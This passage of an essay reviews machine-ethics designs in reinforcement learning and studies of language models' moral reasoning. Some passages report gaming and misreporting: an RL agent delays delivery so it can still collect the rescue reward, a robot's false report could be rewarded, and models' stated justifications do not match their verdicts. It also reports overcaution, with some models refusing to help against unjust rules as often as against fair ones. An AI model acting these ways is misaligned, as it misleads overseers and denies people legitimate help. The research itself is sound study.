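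r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, and a robot receives −5 for breaking a promise, with no rewards afterwards. If α is 0.5, its estimate for that action drops to −2.5, then to −3.75 if the same thing happens again. After training, the robot takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

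### Three ways to encode a promise

Suppose a robot has promised to bring Ann her medicine. Someone then offers it a job that earns 10 points but would make it miss the delivery. The state has to record that the promise is still open, because otherwise a reward calculated from the state could not reflect the promise.

The simplest method subtracts a penalty for a broken promise from the robot's ordinary reward. Suppose the robot can earn 10 points now by taking a job that will make it break a promise due 20 steps later. A penalty of 11 would outweigh the 10 points if it applied immediately, but a discount factor of 0.9 reduces it to 11 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.3. The penalty would have to be more than 82 to make the robot refuse the job. Few people think a promise is less binding because it falls due next month, but discounting has that effect unless someone corrects for the delay.

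The second method gives promises a separate reward. Taking the job scores (10, −1) and refusing it scores (0, 0), where the second number is −1 if the agent breaks a promise. The agent still needs a rule for comparing these pairs. A weighted sum combines each pair into a single reward, while a lexical rule compares the promise scores first and uses the job scores only to break ties.

The third method, a constraint, limits how many promises the robot may break and lets it maximise its ordinary reward within that limit. With a limit of zero, the robot refuses the job however much it pays. But it also leaves a drowning person in the water if a rescue would make it late, which is the wrong verdict in case C.

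Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, formulates one scenario in all three ways. An agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If it collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them into the water, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent pulls them out. A constraint that forbids both pushing people in and letting them drown can leave the agent with no permissible action, because the only way to reach a drowning person in time may be to risk pushing someone else in.

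A weighted sum always has a best action, but the weight has to suit the environment. Dargasz used an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to find the smallest weight at which the best policy is also morally best. This weight was 0.53 if the agent always started from the same situation and 3.56 if it could start from any. The second is larger because an agent about to deliver its package needs a larger incentive to turn back for a rescue.

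### What one reward cannot express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any such reward. One of its examples, also discussed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), has two states with two actions each, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states.

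Renaming the actions in one state turns this into a rule of equal treatment. Suppose an agent deals with applicants from Northtown and then Southtown, can be strict or lenient with each, and must treat both towns the same way. Each choice for each town adds a fixed amount to the total reward, so the two equal policies together earn as much as the two unequal ones together. The equal policies therefore can't both earn more than both unequal ones.

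Weighted sums failed on wrongful promises because of the same contradiction, and the solution is similar. If the state also records how the agent treated the last applicant, the reward can penalise treating the next one differently. The limit therefore depends on what the state contains, and someone has to realise that the last decision matters.

Optional good deeds cause a related problem. Suppose an agent has two chances to help someone and has to take at least one of them. Helping the first time, the second time or both times is permissible, and only never helping is wrong. If the reward makes the three permissible policies equally good, skipping either chance doesn't lower the total reward, so never helping scores just as well. Abel and colleagues use an example of this form. A reward for each act of help would rank never helping last, but a maximiser would then help both times, as if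 the second act were also a duty.

In the other example that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* takes from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they earn the same total under any reward function. Parfit's gangster would therefore score the same as an honest customer as long as the coffee shop's security camera worked.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study agents with several rewards, such as one for jobs and one for promises. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum gives the same ranking. Apart from a few degenerate cases, this rules out

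- ranking policies by their result on whichever objective they do worst on
- ranking the objectives lexically
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
- maximising one objective subject to a threshold on another.

Suppose an agent gives one meal a day to either Abe or Bert and should do the best it can for whichever of them is worse off. A Markov reward assigns a fixed amount to feeding each person. If the amounts differ, the agent always feeds the same person. If they are equal, feeding only Abe earns as much reward as taking turns. Adding a tally of past meals to the state would solve this small problem, but the number of states would grow with every meal and person.

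These theorems concern the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate note that for any one policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it the best. They want the whole ranking to be right because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. That is reasonable, but the theorems don't imply that every agent with a single reward will behave badly. With a large enough weight, the best policy in the bridge scenario puts morality first, although a poorly trained agent may not.

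### Rewards learned from comparisons

Designers who can't write a suitable reward can try to learn one from people. The usual method shows people pairs of actions or answers, asks which they prefer, and fits a reward r using the formula

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability that a is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as a's reward rises further above the other. If 60 per cent of people prefer a, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An agent that maximises r alone will then choose a every time, just as it would if 99 per cent preferred it. As with majority labels, if a group is outvoted on every question, the agent never chooses what that group prefers.

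Developers of language models often add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, which makes the result less extreme. If the model initially chose *a* and *b* equally often, one size of penalty would lead it to choose *a* 60 per cent of the time, but a tenth of that penalty would lead it to choose *a* about 98 per cent of the time. The model therefore reproduces the split among the people only if the developers happen to pick the right penalty.

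The gap also measures how far people agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99 per cent of people prefer returning a borrowed pen to keeping it, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. That is about 11 times the gap for a 60/40 split over whether to break a promise when doing so would save three people and cause one death. An agent that had to choose between the two would give priority to returning the pen. Direct comparisons between pens and lives would correct this if the training data included them.

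*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) raises two further problems with training on human feedback. The agent may not reproduce its moral behaviour in a new environment, and the only justification it can give for an action is that the action maximised the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik add that people accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" more readily from each other than from a machine.

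### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Experiments in the bridge scenario show that an agent can score well and still miss the purpose of its reward. Dargasz trained one agent on a weighted sum that rewarded deliveries and rescues and penalised pushing people. In 1,000 test episodes it made every delivery, pushed nobody and earned the full reward for rescues in the 874 episodes in which someone fell in. But it had learned a peculiarity of that map, and went to the spot where people fell in and waited there instead of going straight to the delivery point.

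On another map, an agent of the same kind stood next to the delivery point but walked around it. Delivering the package ended the training episode, so the agent had probably learned that if it delivered early, it would miss the reward for a rescue. Outside the simulation, it could have delivered the package and then saved the person.

Dargasz also trained a neural network only to carry out rescues. It scored 536 points in the 537 episodes in which someone fell into the water. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the network scored only 99 points in 396 such episodes, because it kept going to the old spot. From the first score alone, most people would have concluded that the network had learned to save people from drowning.

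Dargasz wrote these rewards by hand, and they were roughly right about what mattered. A reward learned from comparisons can also be wrong about what matters. For example, if people judge a robot by its reports, a false report that Ann has her medicine may receive as high a reward as a true one.

### What the number stands for

Knoks and Slavkovik ask what a reward means in moral terms. They distinguish four main families of moral concepts:

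- Right and wrong, along with "required" and "permissible", do not come in degrees.
- Good and bad do come in degrees, and some things are neither.
- A response is fitting if it gets things right. Someone who gives to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, but someone who gives in order to look good does not.
- Reasons count for or against an act. They differ in strength and in kind.

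They illustrate the difference with a promise to meet a friend for dinner, which you can keep only by letting a child drown. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason against it, which is why you should apologise to your friend afterwards. If an agent's reward is 1 for saving the child minus 0.5 for breaking the promise, the total is 0.5. It would be the same for a small favour that broke no promise, so the agent can't tell from the total that it owes anyone an apology.

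A reward can't represent whether an action is right, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. Knoks and Slavkovik think an action is right by the agent's standard if it belongs to the best policy, so even an action with a negative reward can be right. The reward also doesn't work well as a measure of how good an action is or as a reason to do it, because an ordinary reward function returns one number, while an action usually has several good and bad aspects and there are several reasons for and against it. They also doubt that reasons of different kinds can always be added up.

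Knoks and Slavkovik use these distinctions to assess three designs. In the first, by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), an agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake three people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The agent can first ask a companion which is ethical, and the best policy is to ask and then act on the answer. They approve of the separate moral reward because it gives "right" and "wrong" a clear meaning. But that reward implies that killing the people is right in one of the two situations. The example looks worse if the agent can't ask, because killing then has an expected reward of 1.5 and baking only 0.5, assuming both situations are equally likely and a wrong guess earns nothing.

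In the second design, Noothigattu and colleagues taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. One policy maximised the game score, another maximised a reward learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and a third component chose between the two policies at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward mixes the ban on eating ghosts with points for playing well, so the system has no purely moral standard. This is a fair criticism of the design, but they also conclude that there is therefore no basis for calling the behaviour moral. People judge each other's acts without access to any internal standard, and an observer could judge Pac-Man the same way.

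The third design, by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed lexical order. It comes closest to what Knoks and Slavkovik want, because different rewards can stand for different kinds of reasons. But Knoks and Slavkovik object to the fixed ranking, since a promise may matter less than someone's welfare in one situation and more in another. They also object that one of the values is the agent's own achievement, which can rank above some of the moral values.

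### Maximising under a deontic constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express the agent's task as a reward and its duties in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A home-care robot might earn points for working quickly but have a duty to ensure, with a probability of at least 0.95, that it stays out of private rooms until it has delivered the medicine.

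Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the duty. For each action available in each state, it calculates how likely the robot is to satisfy the duty if it takes that action and then returns to the current policy. It discards actions below the required probability and picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the final policy satisfies the duty and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it could require changing several states' actions at once.

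The proof does not seem to account for procrastination. Suppose the robot is at Ann's door and its current policy is to hand over the medicine. Waiting for one step and then handing it over also fulfils the duty, so waiting passes the test. If waiting earns more reward, the algorithm makes it the action for that state. The robot will then wait every time it is in that state, and Ann will never get her medicine. Adding a deadline to the duty and a clock to the state should prevent this.

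The tests used two tiny environments, with four and six states. In one of them, the basic algorithm settled on a policy that scored 26 points, while the best policy scored 79. Adding occasional random actions helped, but when the robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

The experiments show that a program can handle a logical duty and a numerical reward together without converting one into the other. The designers still have to write the duty, label the hazards and choose the probability threshold. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components, but those rates hardly determine how reliably someone should keep a promise. They also leave conflicts between duties for later work, so the method can't yet represent a promise that should give way to a rescue.

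### Reasons and a moral judge

Dargasz's main design handles conflicts between obligations. The agent starts without any moral rules. Labels supply the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is in the water, and the agent learns rules that link each fact to an obligation, along with a ranking of those rules. If no available action satisfies both of two obligations, the agent follows the higher-ranked one, or picks at random if it has not learned which ranks higher. When the agent has to achieve something, such as a rescue, a network that has learned to do it takes control. When the agent has to avoid something, such as pushing people, it only rules out the risky actions, and the delivery network chooses from the rest.

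A moral judge corrects the agent case by case. If the agent ignores a drowning person, the judge names the obligation the agent violated and the fact that gave rise to that obligation. The agent adds the rule linking the two if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it was following. People could act as the judge, but these experiments used a program that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them.

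After training, the agent made all 1,000 deliveries and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone fell into the water. It pushed people into the water in all 44 episodes in which it had detected a conflict, and in no others. The agent with the weighted reward had pushed nobody. It would have lost a full point for a push, but it lost almost nothing by waiting a moment for the bridge to clear, and it still had time for the rescue. The ranked rules did not factor in how much time was left.

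Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge did not know how long people could stay afloat or how likely a collision was to push someone in. That is reasonable in those circumstances, but the agent behaves much the same when drowning becomes more likely. In one test, Dargasz started the agent in the conflict 1,000 times, with a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step. It pushed someone in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When the chance rose to 30 per cent, it pushed someone in 450 times and completed 413 rescues.

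Three ranked rules would be enough for the promise cases. The lowest is to keep promises, the next is to save people in danger, and the highest is not to cause anyone's death. The agent would then keep its promise in cases B and D and break it in case C. It would also refuse to cause one death to save three people, or even three thousand. Some people would agree with that, but the ranking cannot represent the view that the numbers matter. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to a fixed ranking of values applies here too, although the judge can add new rules.

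Errors are easier to find in this design than in a single network. An observer can see which rule the agent followed, and after the dangerous spot moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network. But the designers chose the facts that the labels record, the judge's rules, the level of risk at which an action counts as unsafe, and the reward for each network. These choices can conflict. The judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the network meant to prevent pushing was trained with a penalty only for actual pushes. The agent therefore had the right rule by the judge's standards, but its network was trained on a different definition of breaking it.

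### How hard the best action is to compute

Even a designer with the right moral score would face limits on computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, starts with an agent that can look up the moral value of any action or plan. To find the best single action, it looks up each action once, so twice as many actions take twice as long. If it can combine actions into a plan, n actions give 2ⁿ − 1 possible plans, and more if the order matters. Four actions give 15 plans, or 64 counting different orders, while 20 actions give about a million, or 6.6 billion billion counting different orders. The agent may have to check them all, because the value of a plan need not be the sum of the values of its actions. For example, breaking a promise may be fine if the agent warns the other person in time, but not if it gives no warning.

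Real agents also have to predict the effects of their actions. A common method represents causes and effects as a network of probabilities. Calculating the probability of an event in such a network is NP-hard in general, so no method can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which Stenseke and most computer scientists reject. Approximating the probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard.

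Planning is harder still for an agent that can't observe everything relevant, because it has to plan for every state it might be in and account for what it could learn by looking or asking. With a fixed number of steps, finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem and probably harder. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can solve every instance.

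Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible follows if "perfect" means finding the best action in every possible situation, which people can't do either. The results describe the worst cases, and a robot that only has to decide whether to be late for Ann may have five options and a few likely consequences to consider. But the results suggest that a machine with more options, and consequences further ahead to consider, will have to rely on approximations or simple rules, which may miss the action that would score highest by its own measure.

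*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes how such a machine, with limited resources, has to trade off considering more of those affected against tracing the consequences further. For example, if following one person through one day takes one unit of resources, 1,000 units cover ten people for 100 days or 100 people for ten days. Two agents with the same values could therefore disagree about whether to break a promise, because one looked at how breaking it would affect one person over the next three months and the other at how it would affect everyone over the next week.

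## Tests of whether systems share people's reasons as well as their verdicts

One of Dargasz's networks scored almost perfectly on rescues because it had learned where people usually fell into the water. A system that judges cases can also get the right answers for a poor reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas's team thinks proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

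### Rules that fit the same verdicts

The promise classifier's two sets of weights gave the same verdicts on cases A to D but different verdicts on (1, 3, 1), here called case E. Two simple rules stated in words also match on A to D and differ on E. Under both rules, an act is wrong if it breaks a promise without saving anyone. An act is also wrong under the balance rule if it causes more deaths than it prevents, and under the no-deaths rule if it causes any deaths.

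| Case | (P, S, L) | Balance rule | No-deaths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | Permissible | Permissible |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | Permissible | Permissible |
| D | (1, 1, 5) | Wrong | Wrong |
| E | (1, 3, 1) | Permissible | Wrong |

Many other rules also fit cases A to D. If the numbers of lives saved and lost each run from 0 to 5, there are 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 possible rows. Four have labels, so the other 68 can be labelled in 2⁶⁸ ways, or about 300 billion billion. Nearly all of these are absurd, and a learning program built to favour simple rules will avoid them, but both rules in the table are simple.

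More test cases help only if the two rules give different verdicts on them, so a thousand more cases in which nobody dies would not tell the rules apart. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen that can be adapted into a better test. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium or a small slice of cake takes the medium one. Perhaps she thinks it greedy to take the largest slice, or she just wants a medium one. If the host offers only medium and small slices next time, a guest who is avoiding the largest slice will take the small one, while a guest who wants a medium slice will take the medium one again.

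Test cases can distinguish between two reasons only if the reasons lead to different choices in some case. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories give essentially the same verdicts. If he is right, no set of test cases could reveal which of the three someone held. Dietrich and List compare this to scientific theories that predict the same observations but explain them differently. They think a full account of a moral theory has to specify which properties of an act matter and how they matter, as well as the verdicts. To learn which properties matter to a person or a machine, and how, a tester may have to ask for reasons.

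### The principles that people and models choose

For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, researchers at the University of Ljubljana asked people and language models for both verdicts and reasons. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, and left out many that someone could answer from the wording or general knowledge. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and their majority verdict became the standard. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models.

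The three leading models agreed with the majority at rates of 0.883 to 0.889. Pairs of annotators agreed at a rate of 0.881, so by this measure the models look about as good as another person. This comparison slightly favours the models, because matching a majority of three is easier than matching one person. The annotators' rate implies that each matched the majority about 94 per cent of the time, though partly because their own votes helped to form it.

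On commonsense items, anyone who judged an act wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The excuse items used the same ten principles and added a single choice of what was wrong or right with the excuse. The justice items had only a single choice, so the last two rows of the table give simple rates of agreement.

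| Reasons compared | Between annotators | Between leading models | Between annotators and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, items about excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Ground of the justice verdict | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

On commonsense items, people and models both chose harm as the principle most often. The leading models chose respect more often than people did (25.7 against 18.4 per cent of all choices), while people more often chose truthfulness and promise-keeping. On the items about excuses, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9 per cent), but models chose it much less often and favoured harm, respect and justice. This could matter in case B, where the agent breaks a promise for nothing. A system that condemned the act only because it harmed the other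 person would permit it if the broken promise harmed nobody.

In one excuse, a driver refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The annotators and models all rejected it. Two of the three annotators marked the theft as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked the excuse as "morally wrong". If the driver had instead borrowed the car from a sister, irrelevance would still be a reason to reject the excuse, but moral wrongness would not. However, several models also chose "morally wrong" for someone who won't walk the dog today because they walked it yesterday. The models may have applied that label to bad excuses in general, so part of the difference could come from how people and models used the labels.

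### How much the difference in reasons shows

One objection is that people disagree about reasons too. Two annotators had an overlap of only 0.420 on commonsense items, and on excuses the gap between people and models was 0.03. The figures for people and models also include the weaker open models. Overlap also depends on how many principles each side chooses. If a model chooses three and a person chooses one, the overlap can't exceed a third, even when the model's three include the person's choice.

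So the overlap figures alone are weak evidence that models judge on different grounds. The direction of the differences is better evidence. Three models from different companies resembled each other more than the annotators did, and as a group they gave less weight to promise-keeping than the annotators. But there were only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and other people might have chosen differently.

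The results show that agreement on verdicts is a poor guide to agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched people's verdicts almost equally often, but the mix of principles Gemini chose differed from people's much more than Claude's did.

A more serious objection is that a model's stated reason may have played no part in producing its verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* accepts this and treats stated reasons only as something the model expresses. One way to test for the problem is to add an irrelevant detail to a case and see whether the verdict changes while the explanation stays the same.

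In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short anecdotes, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant anecdotes made Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, an average of 30 percentage points less likely to choose the better act. Most of the drop came from having any anecdote at all, since unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

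The team also asked models to judge 250 real quarrels from Reddit and explain their verdicts. Anecdotes changed the probabilities of some verdicts by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values in the explanations did not change significantly. This suggests that the explanations left out part of what was affecting the verdicts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both sides in a quarrel can appeal to the same value, such as fairness. The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiments.

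*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that some of the 13 models it covers gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. Nearly all the models' explanations used language typical of the two highest of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Model size and prompting made little difference to this. The paper suggests that the models may have learned the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning in training without the reasoning itself, though it presents this as an inference from correlations.

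### Relevant features among irrelevant details

We can judge whether a stated reason is a good one even if it did not produce the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) did this in two experiments comparing six language models with people who had no training in ethics. They presented the experiments in *Discerning What Matters* at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

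The first experiment used 12 short scenarios from published research. For each, the models and people listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among these features by importance, said why each feature mattered, gave an overall judgement and named any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better answer on each of the five tasks.

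Kilov and colleagues turned these choices into scores with the same formula that researchers use to fit rewards to people's preferences. The non-experts' answers score zero, so a model that scores 0.33 would beat them about 58 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any task.

For the second experiment, the team wrote 12 new scenarios in which the relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details and the wording gave fewer moral cues. They also added answers from professional philosophers. These are the scores for identifying relevant features, with the expected share of wins against non-experts in brackets:

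| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

Four models had beaten the non-experts at this task on the published scenarios, but none did on the new ones, and three did significantly worse. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from the non-experts in giving reasons for the features or reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

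Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests exaggerate models' abilities because someone has already picked out what matters. That is plausible, but other things changed besides the addition of irrelevant details. The new scenarios could not have been in the models' training data, whereas the published ones might have been. The human answers came from new participants, and most of the assessors now lived in the United Kingdom instead of North America. The team also selected the best human answer to each scenario but used each model's first answer, so the models' answers were compared with something better than a typical person's.

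The assessors may not have been reliable judges either. On average, about 73 per cent of them agreed on which answer was better. If they had chosen at random, the larger side would still have averaged a little over 60 per cent, because a group of around ten usually does not split evenly. The philosophers' answers did no better than the non-experts' on any task. Perhaps philosophers are no better than non-experts at everyday moral problems, or the assessors could not recognise a better answer.

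### Results for newer models

All six models are now old, and most of the same team has since reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 scenarios and asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features. They then asked again after adding irrelevant details, one of Shaw and colleagues' anecdotes or an unrelated chat. Another program turned the features into lists of numbers and measured how similar the two answers were, with a maximum score of 1.

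When irrelevant material was added, the models often listed more or fewer features than before, but their average similarity scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for answers about unrelated scenarios. The models' answers therefore still reflected the scenario as a whole.

The measure averages over all the features, so it could still miss a serious mistake. Suppose a model lists eight features of a case but, when the case contains irrelevant details, leaves out one of them, the broken promise. If the other seven score 0.86 and the promise scores only 0.61, the average is 0.83. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues also point out that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. Their experiment had no human answers for comparison, so it does not show whether models now notice as much as people do.

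Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Strong models' analyses had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists, while the models had written answers. When they asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, the models' checklists covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points.

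This is good evidence that models can name most of the considerations a philosopher would. But four very small models scored between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones. The checklists from one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, covered 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, but in Shaw and colleagues' experiment an irrelevant anecdote could greatly change that model's choices in clear cases. A model can evidently list the right considerations without its verdicts depending reliably on them.

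Zhu and Lazar also rewrote 44 per cent of the philosophers' points because they were too specific, which raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. Some of the original points combined several demands, but more general points are also easier to satisfy. Zhu and Lazar say their results leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

### Whether changing the reasons changes the verdict

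If a system treats a consideration as a reason, changing the strength of that consideration should affect the system's choices. Lazar describes a test of this in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He and his colleagues wrote 100 series of seven statements, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the one before. A series might run from saving one life to saving seven. They had models choose between each statement and each of 30 unrelated ones, 20 times per pair.

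A model that prefers saving more lives should choose the later statements in that series at least as often as the earlier ones, whatever the alternative is. The best models followed this pattern 70 to 80 per cent of the time. GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, followed it 10 per cent of the time. When asked directly, models had put the statements in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. They therefore identified the stronger reason more consistently than they acted on it when comparing the statements with something else.

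In another experiment, Lazar's group asked models to help people get round rules. Some rules were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, while in other cases the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate either way, and Grok mostly helped either way. Claude and Gemini distinguished better between the two kinds of request. Because most rules deserve obedience, a model that refuses either way will often give the right verdict, but its verdict doesn't depend on whether the rule deserves to be obeyed.

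Lazar now thinks the problem of getting models to reason about a single case in text is "either solved or solvable". He thinks work remains on making them coherent across cases and on getting them to act on reasons as well as recognise them.

### Which parts of moral reasoning the tests cover

Most tests have measured something narrower than whether systems share people's reasons as well as their verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models.

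| What the papers examined | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 |
| Whether verdicts match a reference standard, such as annotators' labels | 52 |
| Justifications for verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Quality of reasoning | 27 |
| Sensitivity to morally relevant features | 23 |
| Whether a model can tell that it needs more information | 3 |
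| Whether the justification is the real basis of the verdict | 0 |

Of the six parts of moral reasoning, researchers have therefore tested reaching a verdict by far the most. They have tested noticing less, and mostly in an easy form. Almost every paper used short descriptions in which someone had already selected the important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. The newer experiments add irrelevant material, but their prompts still ask for the morally relevant features, which reveals that there are some. An assistant booking a holiday would have to notice a promise in one of the e-mails it is reading without such a hint.

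Researchers have tested how models weigh reasons mainly by asking the models to state the weights. The assessors in the IASEAI study judged whether a model's division of 100 points looked sensible, but not whether its verdicts followed from that division. If they do, a model that gives 70 points to a promise and 5 to the cost of a taxi should change its verdict far more often when the promise is removed from the case than when the taxi fare is. The experiment with series of statements comes closer to testing this.

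Tests of whether models apply their judgements to new cases usually change the wording of a case or the strength of one feature. These tests are useful, but they don't cover the harder task of deciding which of two competing analogies fits, such as whether surrogate motherhood is more like babysitting or something else.

Nearly half of the 69 papers collected written justifications, and 66 tested models on a fixed set of cases. Giving reasons to others also involves answering their objections. Someone who defends breaking a promise, for example, may have to answer a friend who points out that there was time to call first. To answer well, the person has to judge whether the objection defeats the original reason, which a single written answer doesn't test.

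There is least evidence on whether models revise their moral judgements for reasons. Lazar takes his idea of coherence from Rawls's reflective equilibrium, but his experiment measures whether a model's preferences fit together, not how the model responds when they don't. A test of revision could show a model two of its own judgements that conflict, ask it to resolve the conflict, and check whether its verdicts on further cases follow the revised view. The test would also need a control in which the user insists that the model is wrong but gives no argument. A model that changes its judgement just as readily in the control is not revising it for a reason.

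## From what people judge to what is right

A language model that passed such a test, and changed its moral judgements only for reasons, could still be mistaken. All four techniques have this problem, because their data record what people judge or what designers chose to count.

In case E, a broken promise saves three people and causes one death. If 60 out of 100 people call the act wrong, one could argue:

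1. Most people judge that the act is wrong.
2. Whatever most people judge to be wrong is wrong.
3. Therefore the act is wrong.

A survey can establish step 1, but it can't establish step 2, however many people take part.

### Majorities, experts, ideal judges and coherence

Step 2 gives authority to the majority. *Do androids dream of being good people?* objects that people would be outraged if a government told schools to teach children to imitate the majority. Researchers also try to remove bias from their data even when most people surveyed share it, which would make no sense if the majority were always right.

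GenEth relies on ethicists instead, but the order and wording of cases can sway philosophers too. In a study cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Experts are also hard to select. If we choose people because they hold the correct moral views, we must already know which views are correct.

Another option is to ask what people would judge if they were informed, clear-headed and impartial. This deals with ignorance and prejudice in principle, but researchers can't survey such ideal judges, so they have to predict their answers. They must first decide which influences count as distortions, and that can itself be a moral question. For example, they would have to decide whether parents' favouritism towards their own children is a distortion.

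Finally, one could hold that judgements are justified when they fit with each other and with general principles. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a set of beliefs can be coherent without being credible. For example, someone firmly committed to killing at random might make their other beliefs fit that commitment.

### Rawls's decision procedure

John Rawls combined idealised judges with a search for principles in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted a reasonable way to decide between people's conflicting interests, and he began by describing who should judge. Competent judges have at least normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, look for reasons on both sides, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if those interests were theirs. Rawls did not require judges to hold any particular moral principles, because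 he wanted to support principles by showing that they fit competent judges' verdicts. That argument would be circular if judges had to accept the principles to count as competent.

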